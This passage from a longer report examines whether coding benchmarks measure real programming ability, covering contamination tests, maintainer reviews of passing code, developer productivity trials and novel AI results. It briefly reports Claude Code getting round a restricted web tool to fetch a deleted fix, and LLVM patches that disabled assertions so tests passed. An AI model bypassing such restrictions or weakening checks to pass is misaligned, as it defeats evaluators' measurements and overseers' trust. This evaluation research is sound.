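SWE-bench Verified may also have hidden a real difference in ability. OpenAI judged at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks to be flawed, so a model that solved every sound task and no others would score at most 83.6%. Both developers' scores were close to that, which left little room for the better model to score higher. Higher scores were possible, because by September 2026 Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, had recorded 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. Even so, an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as Opus 4.6, but only 43.8% on SWE-rebench's January tasks, 7.9 points behind Opus 4.6.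 The simplest explanation is that Opus 4.6 was better and its SWE-bench Verified score didn't reflect the improvement.

Finally, M2.5 was less consistent than Opus 4.6. SWE-rebench runs every model five times. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 40 of the 57 tasks at least once and M2.5 solved 36. That gap of four tasks is smaller than the gap of about six on a single attempt, so part of M2.5's deficit came from tasks it could solve but didn't solve reliably.

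Comparing two versions of the same model avoids some of these problems. According to a summary of the original SWE-rebench paper, Badertdinov and colleagues found that two versions of DeepSeek-V3 both solved about 21% of fresh tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the older version scored 35% and the newer one 40%, an improvement that apparently didn't carry over to new issues. Neither SWE-bench Verified score was near the benchmark's ceiling, which makes contamination a better explanation here than for M2.5, though extra practice on SWE-bench's repositories could have the same effect.

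### What fresh issues leave untested

Fresh issues test for contamination, but they are a poor test of benchmark-targeted training because SWE-rebench's tasks have the same format as SWE-bench's. Badertdinov has said that leading AI laboratories trained on his team's earlier collection of tasks, which came from the same software as the leaderboard. The Qwen Team used that collection for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which scored 54.4% in February. Any narrow skill produced by that training would raise the SWE-rebench score too.

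The team's selection of tasks also affects the scores. The SWE-rebench team originally warned that scores might be lower than on SWE-bench Verified because people had not checked that every task was solvable. The team now checks the final tasks by hand, but it also lowers every model's score by leaving out easy tasks, since a task that every model solves doesn't help to rank them.

Even a new task may not measure a model's coding ability accurately, because the model may be able to look up the fix. After Badertdinov's team deleted the fix from a repository's history, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, fetched the discussion of the issue from GitHub. When the team restricted Claude Code's web tool, it fetched the discussion with an ordinary command-line program.

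SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches of tasks, which should make extra drops in score easier to distinguish from chance. AI-RADAR's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports an update with 110 Python tasks from March to May 2026 and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) tested models' familiarity with SWE-bench by giving them only the text of an issue and asking which file needed changing. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench tasks and 53% on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. The 53% shows that a model can often work out the file from the issue, which may contain an error message or the name of a function. The 23-point difference suggests that models know SWE-bench's projects better, but those projects are among the most widely used in Python, so a model could know where Django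 keeps its username checks without having seen any particular bug report.

Liang and colleagues also had models repair issues. According to the summary in *What's in a Benchmark?*, models such as OpenAI's o3-mini could still repair most issues but did worse on those from outside SWE-bench.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a finer test for contamination. People divided each issue into small pieces, and the researchers revealed them to the model one at a time, from broad to specific. They then recorded whether the model could name the affected files or functions, explain the repair, or produce lines of the actual fix or its tests. Producing those lines is much stronger evidence than naming a file, especially when the model has seen little of the issue.

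The opposite approach is to compare a model's successful solutions with the originals. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for a benchmark of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The passing solutions differed too much from the original changes to be explained by word-for-word recall. This doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may remember the original programmer's approach but write different code.

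A failure on an unfamiliar bug also does not show that a model normally relies on memory. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 25 bugs that models had failed to repair and whose fixes they had not seen. Fifteen needed changes to several files, and none of the bug reports hinted at the solution. By contrast, 49 of 61 successful repairs involved only one file. A new test with more multi-file repairs would therefore lower scores even if no model had memorised anything.

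### Code from private companies

Models are very unlikely to have memorised fixes to private code, because neither the code nor the fixes are on the public internet. Scale AI acquired 18 private repositories from startups and used them to build a commercial version of SWE-Bench Pro. When Deng and Da introduced the benchmark in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. GPT-5 dropped 8.2 points and Claude Opus 4.1 dropped 4.9, which put Claude Opus 4.1 ahead on the commercial tasks.

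The shared drop might be due to contamination of the public set, or to startups' code being harder to work with. The two sets may also differ in how many of their tasks are faulty. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken applies only to the public set. Scale AI also keeps a held-out set from 12 other open-source repositories with the same kind of licence as the public ones. A drop on that set would be easier to interpret, because its projects are more like those in the public set. But the held-out set protects less against memorised code than the private set does, since anyone can read its repositories.

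Later results show that progress on the public tasks has largely carried over to private code. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reported in September 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest score on both of Scale AI's standardised leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private commercial set. These scores are 38.4 and 33.7 points higher than those of the better of the two 2025 models on each set, so the gain on private tasks was about 88% of the gain on public ones.

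That ratio compares different models, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain from one course of training transfers. Looser limits on cost and steps also probably account for some of the gain on both the public and private tasks. But if models had mainly been memorising the public tasks, scores on private code would not have risen nearly as much. The result is weaker evidence about benchmark-targeted training, because both sets contain the same type of task.

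### Ten tasks from working businesses

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that uses private code and also changes the type of work. Its ten tasks are based on codebases the company licensed from other businesses. In one, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some of its business customers set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. The model must also handle exempt buyers, continue when the tax service rejects an address, and report each settled sale to that service. The instructions state what the business needs, and the model must find out how the existing code and the outside services work.

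Specific Labs tested eight models, each in its developer's harness or another commercial one. It ran each model eight times on every task, for a total of 640 runs.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% |

Vals AI recorded a score of 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified, 80 points above its score on Real-SWE. Sutskever's account predicts this sort of drop when the type of work changes, but almost everything else changed too. Real-SWE's code is private, its tasks require larger changes and involve several outside services, and the model has to discover rules that are specific to one business. A model with no benchmark-targeted training might have dropped just as far. Knowing how long the companies'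 own engineers need for the same ten tasks would give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model.

The benchmark also has only ten tasks. Eight runs per task give a good idea of how reliably a model solves those tasks, but not of how it would do on others. A task that a model always solves adds ten percentage points to its score, and the best and worst models are only 22.6 points apart. Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, since it invests in licensing private code and benefits if developers come to see public benchmarks as inadequate. Real-SWE is good evidence that leading models still fail at some realistic business tasks, but it can't show how much of the failure comes from the way they were trained.

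### The same task in a user's words

Researchers can avoid comparing tasks of unequal difficulty by keeping the task the same and changing only the request. In *RealSWE*, which is unrelated to Specific Labs' benchmark, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did this for 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

They first compared 718 real requests from programmers to coding agents with the instructions in the two benchmarks. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a minor addition such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmarks' instructions contained so little. Most of the others also included details such as the intended behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, or information about the user's system. The real requests were usually casual, while the benchmarks' instructions were usually formal.

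The researchers then used a language model to sort the information in each benchmark instruction into these kinds and rewrite the instruction in a casual style, without the details real users tend to leave out. They kept the code, the reference fix and the hidden tests the same, and ran seven models three times on each version.

| Model | Original request | Realistic request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
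| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average drop was 6.4 points, with a larger drop for bug fixes (9.1) than for new features (3.7). MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, moving from 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 ahead. The paper reports a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but the scores in the table imply a shift of only 1.5.

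Further tests on four of the models showed that missing information caused most of the drop. When the researchers changed only the style and kept all the information, the average score on bug fixes didn't change, and the score on new features fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points. Removing reproduction steps and system details made little difference, but removing the description of what the software should do instead lowered the average score on bug fixes by 8.0 points. For new features, the most useful extra information was why the user wanted the feature. Leaving it out lowered the score by 3.4 points.

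Earlier studies had also rewritten SWE-bench tasks to sound like users' requests. Kim and colleagues point out that one of them, *Saving SWE-Bench*, changed several properties of each request at once, so its results can't show which change mattered.

The rewording in *RealSWE* is also a weak test for contamination. If models depended on recognising the exact text of a famous bug report, a change of style should have lowered their scores, and it didn't. But a model could still recognise a task from the code, error messages and file names, which the researchers deliberately kept.

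The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of benchmark-targeted training either. A model that has practised only on detailed issues may be bad at working out what a vague request means, but any programmer would find a task harder with less information. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on detailed requests and another on sparse ones, then compare how much each copy's score drops when requests give less detail.

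The 6.4 points may also overstate what users lose. The hidden tests require the behaviour described in the original issue, but a user who didn't mention that behaviour might accept any sensible fix. Users can also answer a model's questions or ask for corrections, but each model here had to work from a single message.

The tests included none of the strongest models of the time, which may be better at inferring what a user wants. For the models tested, requests with little detail explain only a modest part of the gap between a high benchmark score and disappointing everyday work.

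## Maintainers' review of code that passed the tests

A clumsy repair of Django's username check can pass every hidden test, but a maintainer of the project might still send it back. To measure how often this happens, the evaluator METR had maintainers review code that models had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR published the results in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. ("PR" is short for pull request, and merging a change means adding it to the project.)

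### Three projects and five models

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the testing tool pytest, and one from Sphinx, which builds documentation. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR took the models' code from Epoch AI's records of five models' attempts at these tasks. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

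The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 reference fixes that their projects had merged. METR did not tell them where any change came from. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or requested improvements and gave their main reason.

Some of the review conditions helped the models. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any, and it removed leftover debugging files. Maintainers may also have recognised fixes that were already in their projects, which would have helped the human code.

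### What the human baseline changes

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference fixes. They rated the average reference fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers disagree. METR treated the 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

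For example, if maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every reference fix passes the tests.

The models passed the tests on a little over half of the tasks. Maintainers would have merged their code on about a fifth of the tasks, or just under a third after the adjustment. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7).

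The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 reference fixes, the true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which by a rough calculation puts the adjusted gap between 18 and 30 points. The gap is large across that range, and it was about as large when METR counted as accepted any change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

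METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and maintainers found a valid fix for only one of them. But METR did not choose those changes at random, and the audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu found overly strict tests in a much larger share of the benchmark. If the tests rejected more good fixes than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller.

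METR usually measures a model by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short and their durations are recorded only in broad ranges.

### Why maintainers rejected the code

The maintainers could reject a change for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to resolve the issue. Poor quality includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, which means that some of the code that passed the tests didn't work.

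The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code failed to resolve the issue. The acceptance rate barely rose with Claude Opus 4. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 did considerably worse than the Anthropic models.

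In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul pointed out that the study's maintainers rarely rejected a change for breaking other code, and argued that judgements of style are partly a matter of opinion. The 68% baseline supports his second point. Still, opinion can't easily explain the whole gap, because the same maintainers rejected only a third of the human-written changes but between half and two-thirds of the AI-written ones that had passed the tests, depending on the model.

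### Is the gap growing?

METR also fitted lines to the scores by release date. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than the test score. If this result holds, progress on the benchmark increasingly overstates progress in usable code, but the result depends heavily on which models and projects are included. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Data included | Average gap, in points | How much slower acceptance rose, in points per year |
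|---|---|---|
| Everything, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Everything, before adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap between the test score and the acceptance rate is clear in every row, but METR calls the evidence for slower improvement in the acceptance rate weak. The difference in the rate of improvement nearly disappears without GPT-5, which METR left out of one analysis because it was not the best model on the benchmark at its release. On scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

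The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and concluded that models' programming had not improved for over a year. It fitted a flat line and a rising line to four of METR's five acceptance rates, used each to predict the fifth, and repeated this with each rate left out in turn. The flat line had a smaller average error (0.0100) than the rising one (0.0129). But a slope estimated from four points is so unstable that a flat line can easily predict better even when there is real improvement. Replies on the forum LessWrong added that METR's series mixes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with larger ones, and stops before Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear advance.

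METR doesn't appear to have repeated the study with newer models. Its *Notes*, a list of its less formal research, had no such update as of mid-November 2026. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has said that even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

### An earlier review of longer tasks

METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, using 18 tasks from its trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average, and the reference fixes averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

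The model passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, one per task, and judged none ready to merge. Only four of these had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not properly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took, so the model's code could still have been a useful start.

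The sample is tiny, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere. The later study corrected several of these weaknesses and found a smaller problem, but its tasks were much easier and it did not count missing tests as a fault.

### Compiler bugs and a stricter benchmark

Later reviews cover harder tasks, and in one of them most of the faults were more serious than bad style. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 229 bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions). An active LLVM maintainer then reviewed every patch that had passed the tests, judging only whether it was sound and worth considering, which is a lower standard than approving it for merging.

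GPT-5 had the best result before review, with passing patches for 51.5% of the bugs, but only 20.1% of the bugs had a valid patch. Across all the models and both harnesses, between 21% and 42% of passing patches were valid. Some of the invalid patches changed an assertion, a built-in check that stops the compiler when something has gone wrong, so that it no longer stopped the compiler. Others changed the wrong part of the code or worked only for the examples in the tests.

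One person made all these judgements and reviewed no human patches for comparison. Human patches might not have done well either, since LLVM's reviewers had accepted fewer than half of the original developers' fixes without asking for changes. The review changed the ranking of the models in only one of the two harnesses, where the bottom two swapped places.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write the grading rules in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from 36 repositories. The graders run hidden tests and check whether the model's own tests detect the original problem and whether the change touches only what it should. A language model judges style. Some requirements are "blockers", and a change that misses any of them scores zero.

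One task was to make a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the right text, but if a programmer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination. The maintainer had made proper use of the function a blocker, so the change scored zero.

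Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 87% on the 50 easiest. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for lesser faults, so these scores are not the share of changes that could be merged. Cognition has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks, and it has since revised this one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revision gives zero to runs that looked up a solution, and Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

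Results from October 2026 suggest that the strongest models lose fairly few points for poor quality on FrontierCode. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a quality penalty of 1.25 to 7.59 points, and a correlation of 0.91 between models' scores on FrontierCode and on DeepSWE, which relies on tests alone. Part of this correlation arises because a change must work to score any points on FrontierCode. The penalty is much smaller than METR's 24 points, but the tasks and grading differ too much for this comparison to show that newer models write more acceptable code.

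### Unmeasured quality and failed generalisation

Sutskever's account predicts that a model will do worse when the work differs from what it practised. But in METR's main study, the maintainers reviewed solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, in the benchmark's own repositories, and the gap still appeared. A model whose skills transferred perfectly to other projects could have the same gap if its code worked but was hard for maintainers to read.

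When maintainers reject passing code for its style or scope, that is evidence that the tests measure only part of good work. When they reject it because it doesn't resolve the issue, the tests failed to detect that the code was wrong. Both problems make benchmark scores too optimistic, and both can occur even if a model's skills transfer well between tasks.

RL could still contribute to the gap. In its 2025 comparison, METR suggested that models trained on automatic rewards may become better at what an automatic grader can check than at everything else. This would be weak transfer from the qualities that earn a reward to those that don't. Tests that accept wrong code during training could have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4's results fit this idea, since it passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but maintainers accepted little more of its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's better code quality shows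 that the pattern need not continue. These finished models may differ in many ways, so a proper test would have maintainers review passing code from the same model before and after RL.

Some of the missing quality may also be easy to obtain. METR says its results don't establish a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems. If a model follows a project's conventions as soon as someone points them out, it was already able to follow them but had no reason to.

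Other qualities that the tests don't measure, such as security, matter more than style. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether code works and whether it is secure, leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. A user may not notice a security flaw until someone exploits it.

Code that is hard to build on also causes problems later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents tasks that built on earlier code, written either by an agent or by a person. The agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code, with a drop of up to 13.1%. The clearest warning signs were subtle changes, such as in how the earlier code checked its inputs and handled errors.

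## Trials and records of working use

The maintainers in METR's review judged code that models had written alone, in a single attempt. At work, a programmer chooses which tasks to give a model, corrects its output, and can write the code by hand instead. Studies of working use therefore measure what a person and a model achieve together.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Random assignment matters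 because developers who decide for themselves may use AI only on the tasks that suit it.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR's later review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unaided attempts showed that the models did fall short on this work. But weak models are only one possible cause of a slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed, including the size of the projects, their quality standards and the developers' limited experience with AI tools.

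The slowdown finding is now out of date, because developers use different models and work with them differently. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because much of what people report about coding models, good or bad, is based on similar impressions.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some of them smaller or newer than those in the first trial. The table shows how much longer (+) or shorter (−) tasks took with AI.

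| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers apparently went from a slowdown to a speed-up, though both of the later confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from the tools. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

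Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth is like the one just described. With AI, all ten take 20 hours instead of 38, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

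Some of the remaining tasks were hard to time because developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, this too made AI look less useful. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so completion times didn't fully capture the difference between the two.

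METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI probably helped these developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), examines how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high figure, it estimates that the tools of late 2025 gave a speed-up of about 20%, which is useful but modest.

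The refusals are also evidence of a kind, since people who turn down paid work rather than work without a tool must value it. But the first trial shows that developers can value a tool that slows them down. One of them told METR simply that they really liked using AI.

### Company experiments and GitHub records

Larger experiments in companies had found bigger benefits, even with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, first posted in 2024) combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code, completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. This may partly explain the contrast with METR's first trial, whose developers knew their projects extremely well. The measures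 also differ, and a count of finished tasks can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces.

Claude Code now writes about 4% of all commits on GitHub, according to METR, and the site's public records show what happens to agents' code after it is proposed. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues followed 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar human-written ones. They merged 46% of the Claude Code pull requests without modification, or about 55% of those they accepted.

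These rates are much higher than in METR's review, where maintainers would have merged the models' code on only about a fifth of the tasks. Better models may account for part of the difference, but the two studies also measured different things. The GitHub developers chose what to give the agent, often refactoring, documentation or tests. They could correct or discard the result before anyone else saw it, and the data exclude failures that never became pull requests. The 84% acceptance rate therefore reflects how people use agents more than how often agents succeed on tasks their users did not choose.

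### Most of the code, but little acceleration

Google's figures show that AI can write much more of a company's code without a matching rise in productivity. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the code. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to the news site Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

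The two findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes the coding three times as fast. The project then takes 60% + 40%/3, or about 73%, of its former time. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain. AI researchers spend some of that remaining time waiting for training runs to finish.

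The 88% is also a useful corrective to benchmark scores, since benchmarks measure what a model does without steering. But programmers may steer a change that the model could have finished alone, and a company may require them to, so the figure doesn't mean that models can handle only 12% of changes by themselves.

A month later, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help scientists to design, train and debug their successors. AI could do this without making the whole process much faster. But "a major factor" is hard to reconcile with "no significant acceleration" unless things changed in the meantime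 or the two statements rely on different measures.

The company also has a stake in both statements, since faster progress impresses customers and investors but counts as a risk in a safety report. The report deserves more weight because it formally assesses this question. According to Decrypt, the report says that the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and attributes the Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

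The successes that companies publicize are better than their average results. The Decoder reports that agents and developers at Google completed one complex code migration (moving existing software to a new language or system) six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who migrated 680,000 lines in under a day, a job that would have taken a team weeks. In each case the company chose the example. Migrations also suit coding models unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and programmers can check the result by running both.

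### Why a speed-up is an indirect measure

An AI model whose skills transfer very well from benchmarks to real work could still save programmers little time, for reasons unrelated to how its developer trained it. Small time savings therefore don't by themselves show that a model's skills fail to transfer.

One reason is the time spent on review. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With a model, the programmer spends 5 minutes writing the request and some time checking the result, and if the result is wrong, does the whole task by hand. If the chance of a correct result is p, the average time in minutes is:

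time with AI = 5 + review time + (1 − p) × 60

The table compares a quick review with a slow one, using invented numbers.

| Chance of a correct result | With 15 minutes of review | With 35 minutes of review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 95% | 23 minutes | 43 minutes |

At a success rate of 50%, the same model saves ten minutes in one project and wastes ten in the other. A demanding project with a lot of old code probably belongs in the right-hand column, and METR recruited its first 16 developers from mature projects. The formula can underestimate the time saved, since a failed attempt often contains something the programmer can use. It can also overestimate the time saved, because it assumes that the review catches every mistake.

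Models also lack context. After five years on a project, a developer knows why an odd piece of code is there, which users depend on it, and what the other maintainers dislike. Much of this isn't written down. An excellent programmer who joined the project that morning would struggle for the same reason, so a model's failure here need not mean that it generalises poorly. Missing details also lowered models' scores in *RealSWE*.

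Slow adoption is another factor, and it matters most for the economic impact that Patel and Sutskever found puzzlingly small. A company gains nothing from a model its staff aren't allowed to use, or from code that waits weeks for approval. The Decoder cites a report that only some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code. Even at Google, the rise from 25% to 75% took more than a year, and it presumably reflects changing habits as well as better models.

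Productivity gains can also make a model seem more broadly capable than it is. Some of METR's participants said they had begun to attempt different types of tasks that suited AI. A programmer who learns which jobs a model does well can save a lot of time even if the model's skills are quite narrow.

A trial could address the question more directly by having the same developers do both short, well-described bug repairs like those in SWE-bench and other kinds of work, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed in each. If benchmark-targeted training is the problem, AI should help much more with the repairs, even after allowing for differences in review time. METR is considering experiments in which it would assign the tasks itself, which would make this comparison possible and stop developers from withholding the tasks on which AI helps most.

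### Success on problems nobody had solved

Another test of generalisation is whether models can solve problems whose solutions no training environment could have contained. Several results from late 2026 count against the idea that models generally fail on new tasks.

In September 2026, programmers used coding agents to break the public record for factoring RSA numbers twice in 16 days. An RSA number is the product of two large primes. Factoring it means recovering those primes, which would break encryption based on that number. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise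 idle machines.

Both men work for companies that sell coding agents, but anyone can check the result by multiplying the two primes. The agents did difficult engineering on a large, specialised program rather than inventing a new way to factor numbers. That is closer to ordinary software work than a mathematical discovery would be. Plentiful hardware also helped.

The other case involves new ideas. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had sought a method that finds one without making random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method in November 2026. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and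 that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

Neither memorization nor narrow practice on benchmark-like tasks can explain this result. Even if models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as Sutskever said in 2025, they can evidently do original work at the highest level in at least some fields.

But people hear about the successes and seldom about the failed attempts. A mathematician with an open problem needs only one success in hundreds of attempts, whereas a programmer who wants a bug fixed needs the first or second attempt to work. A model with a high pass@k but a low pass@1 can therefore produce a celebrated proof and still be unreliable for everyday programming.

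Making many attempts helps only if someone can recognise the right one. Multiplying the factors confirms a factorisation, and experts can check a proof. Automatic graders in RL depend on the same sort of checking, so these successes don't show whether models have improved as much at work that is hard to grade, such as keeping a codebase easy to change. People also guided the work, at least by choosing a problem worth solving.

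In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) scored 20 models on the same eight tasks, which avoided selecting only successes. The tasks are new, open-ended problems in AI research. A model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so the score reflects the choice of experiments more than skill at programming. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They measured how much computing a model's experiments needed to match that attempt's score. A model that needs half as much computing as the expert has a multiplier of 2.

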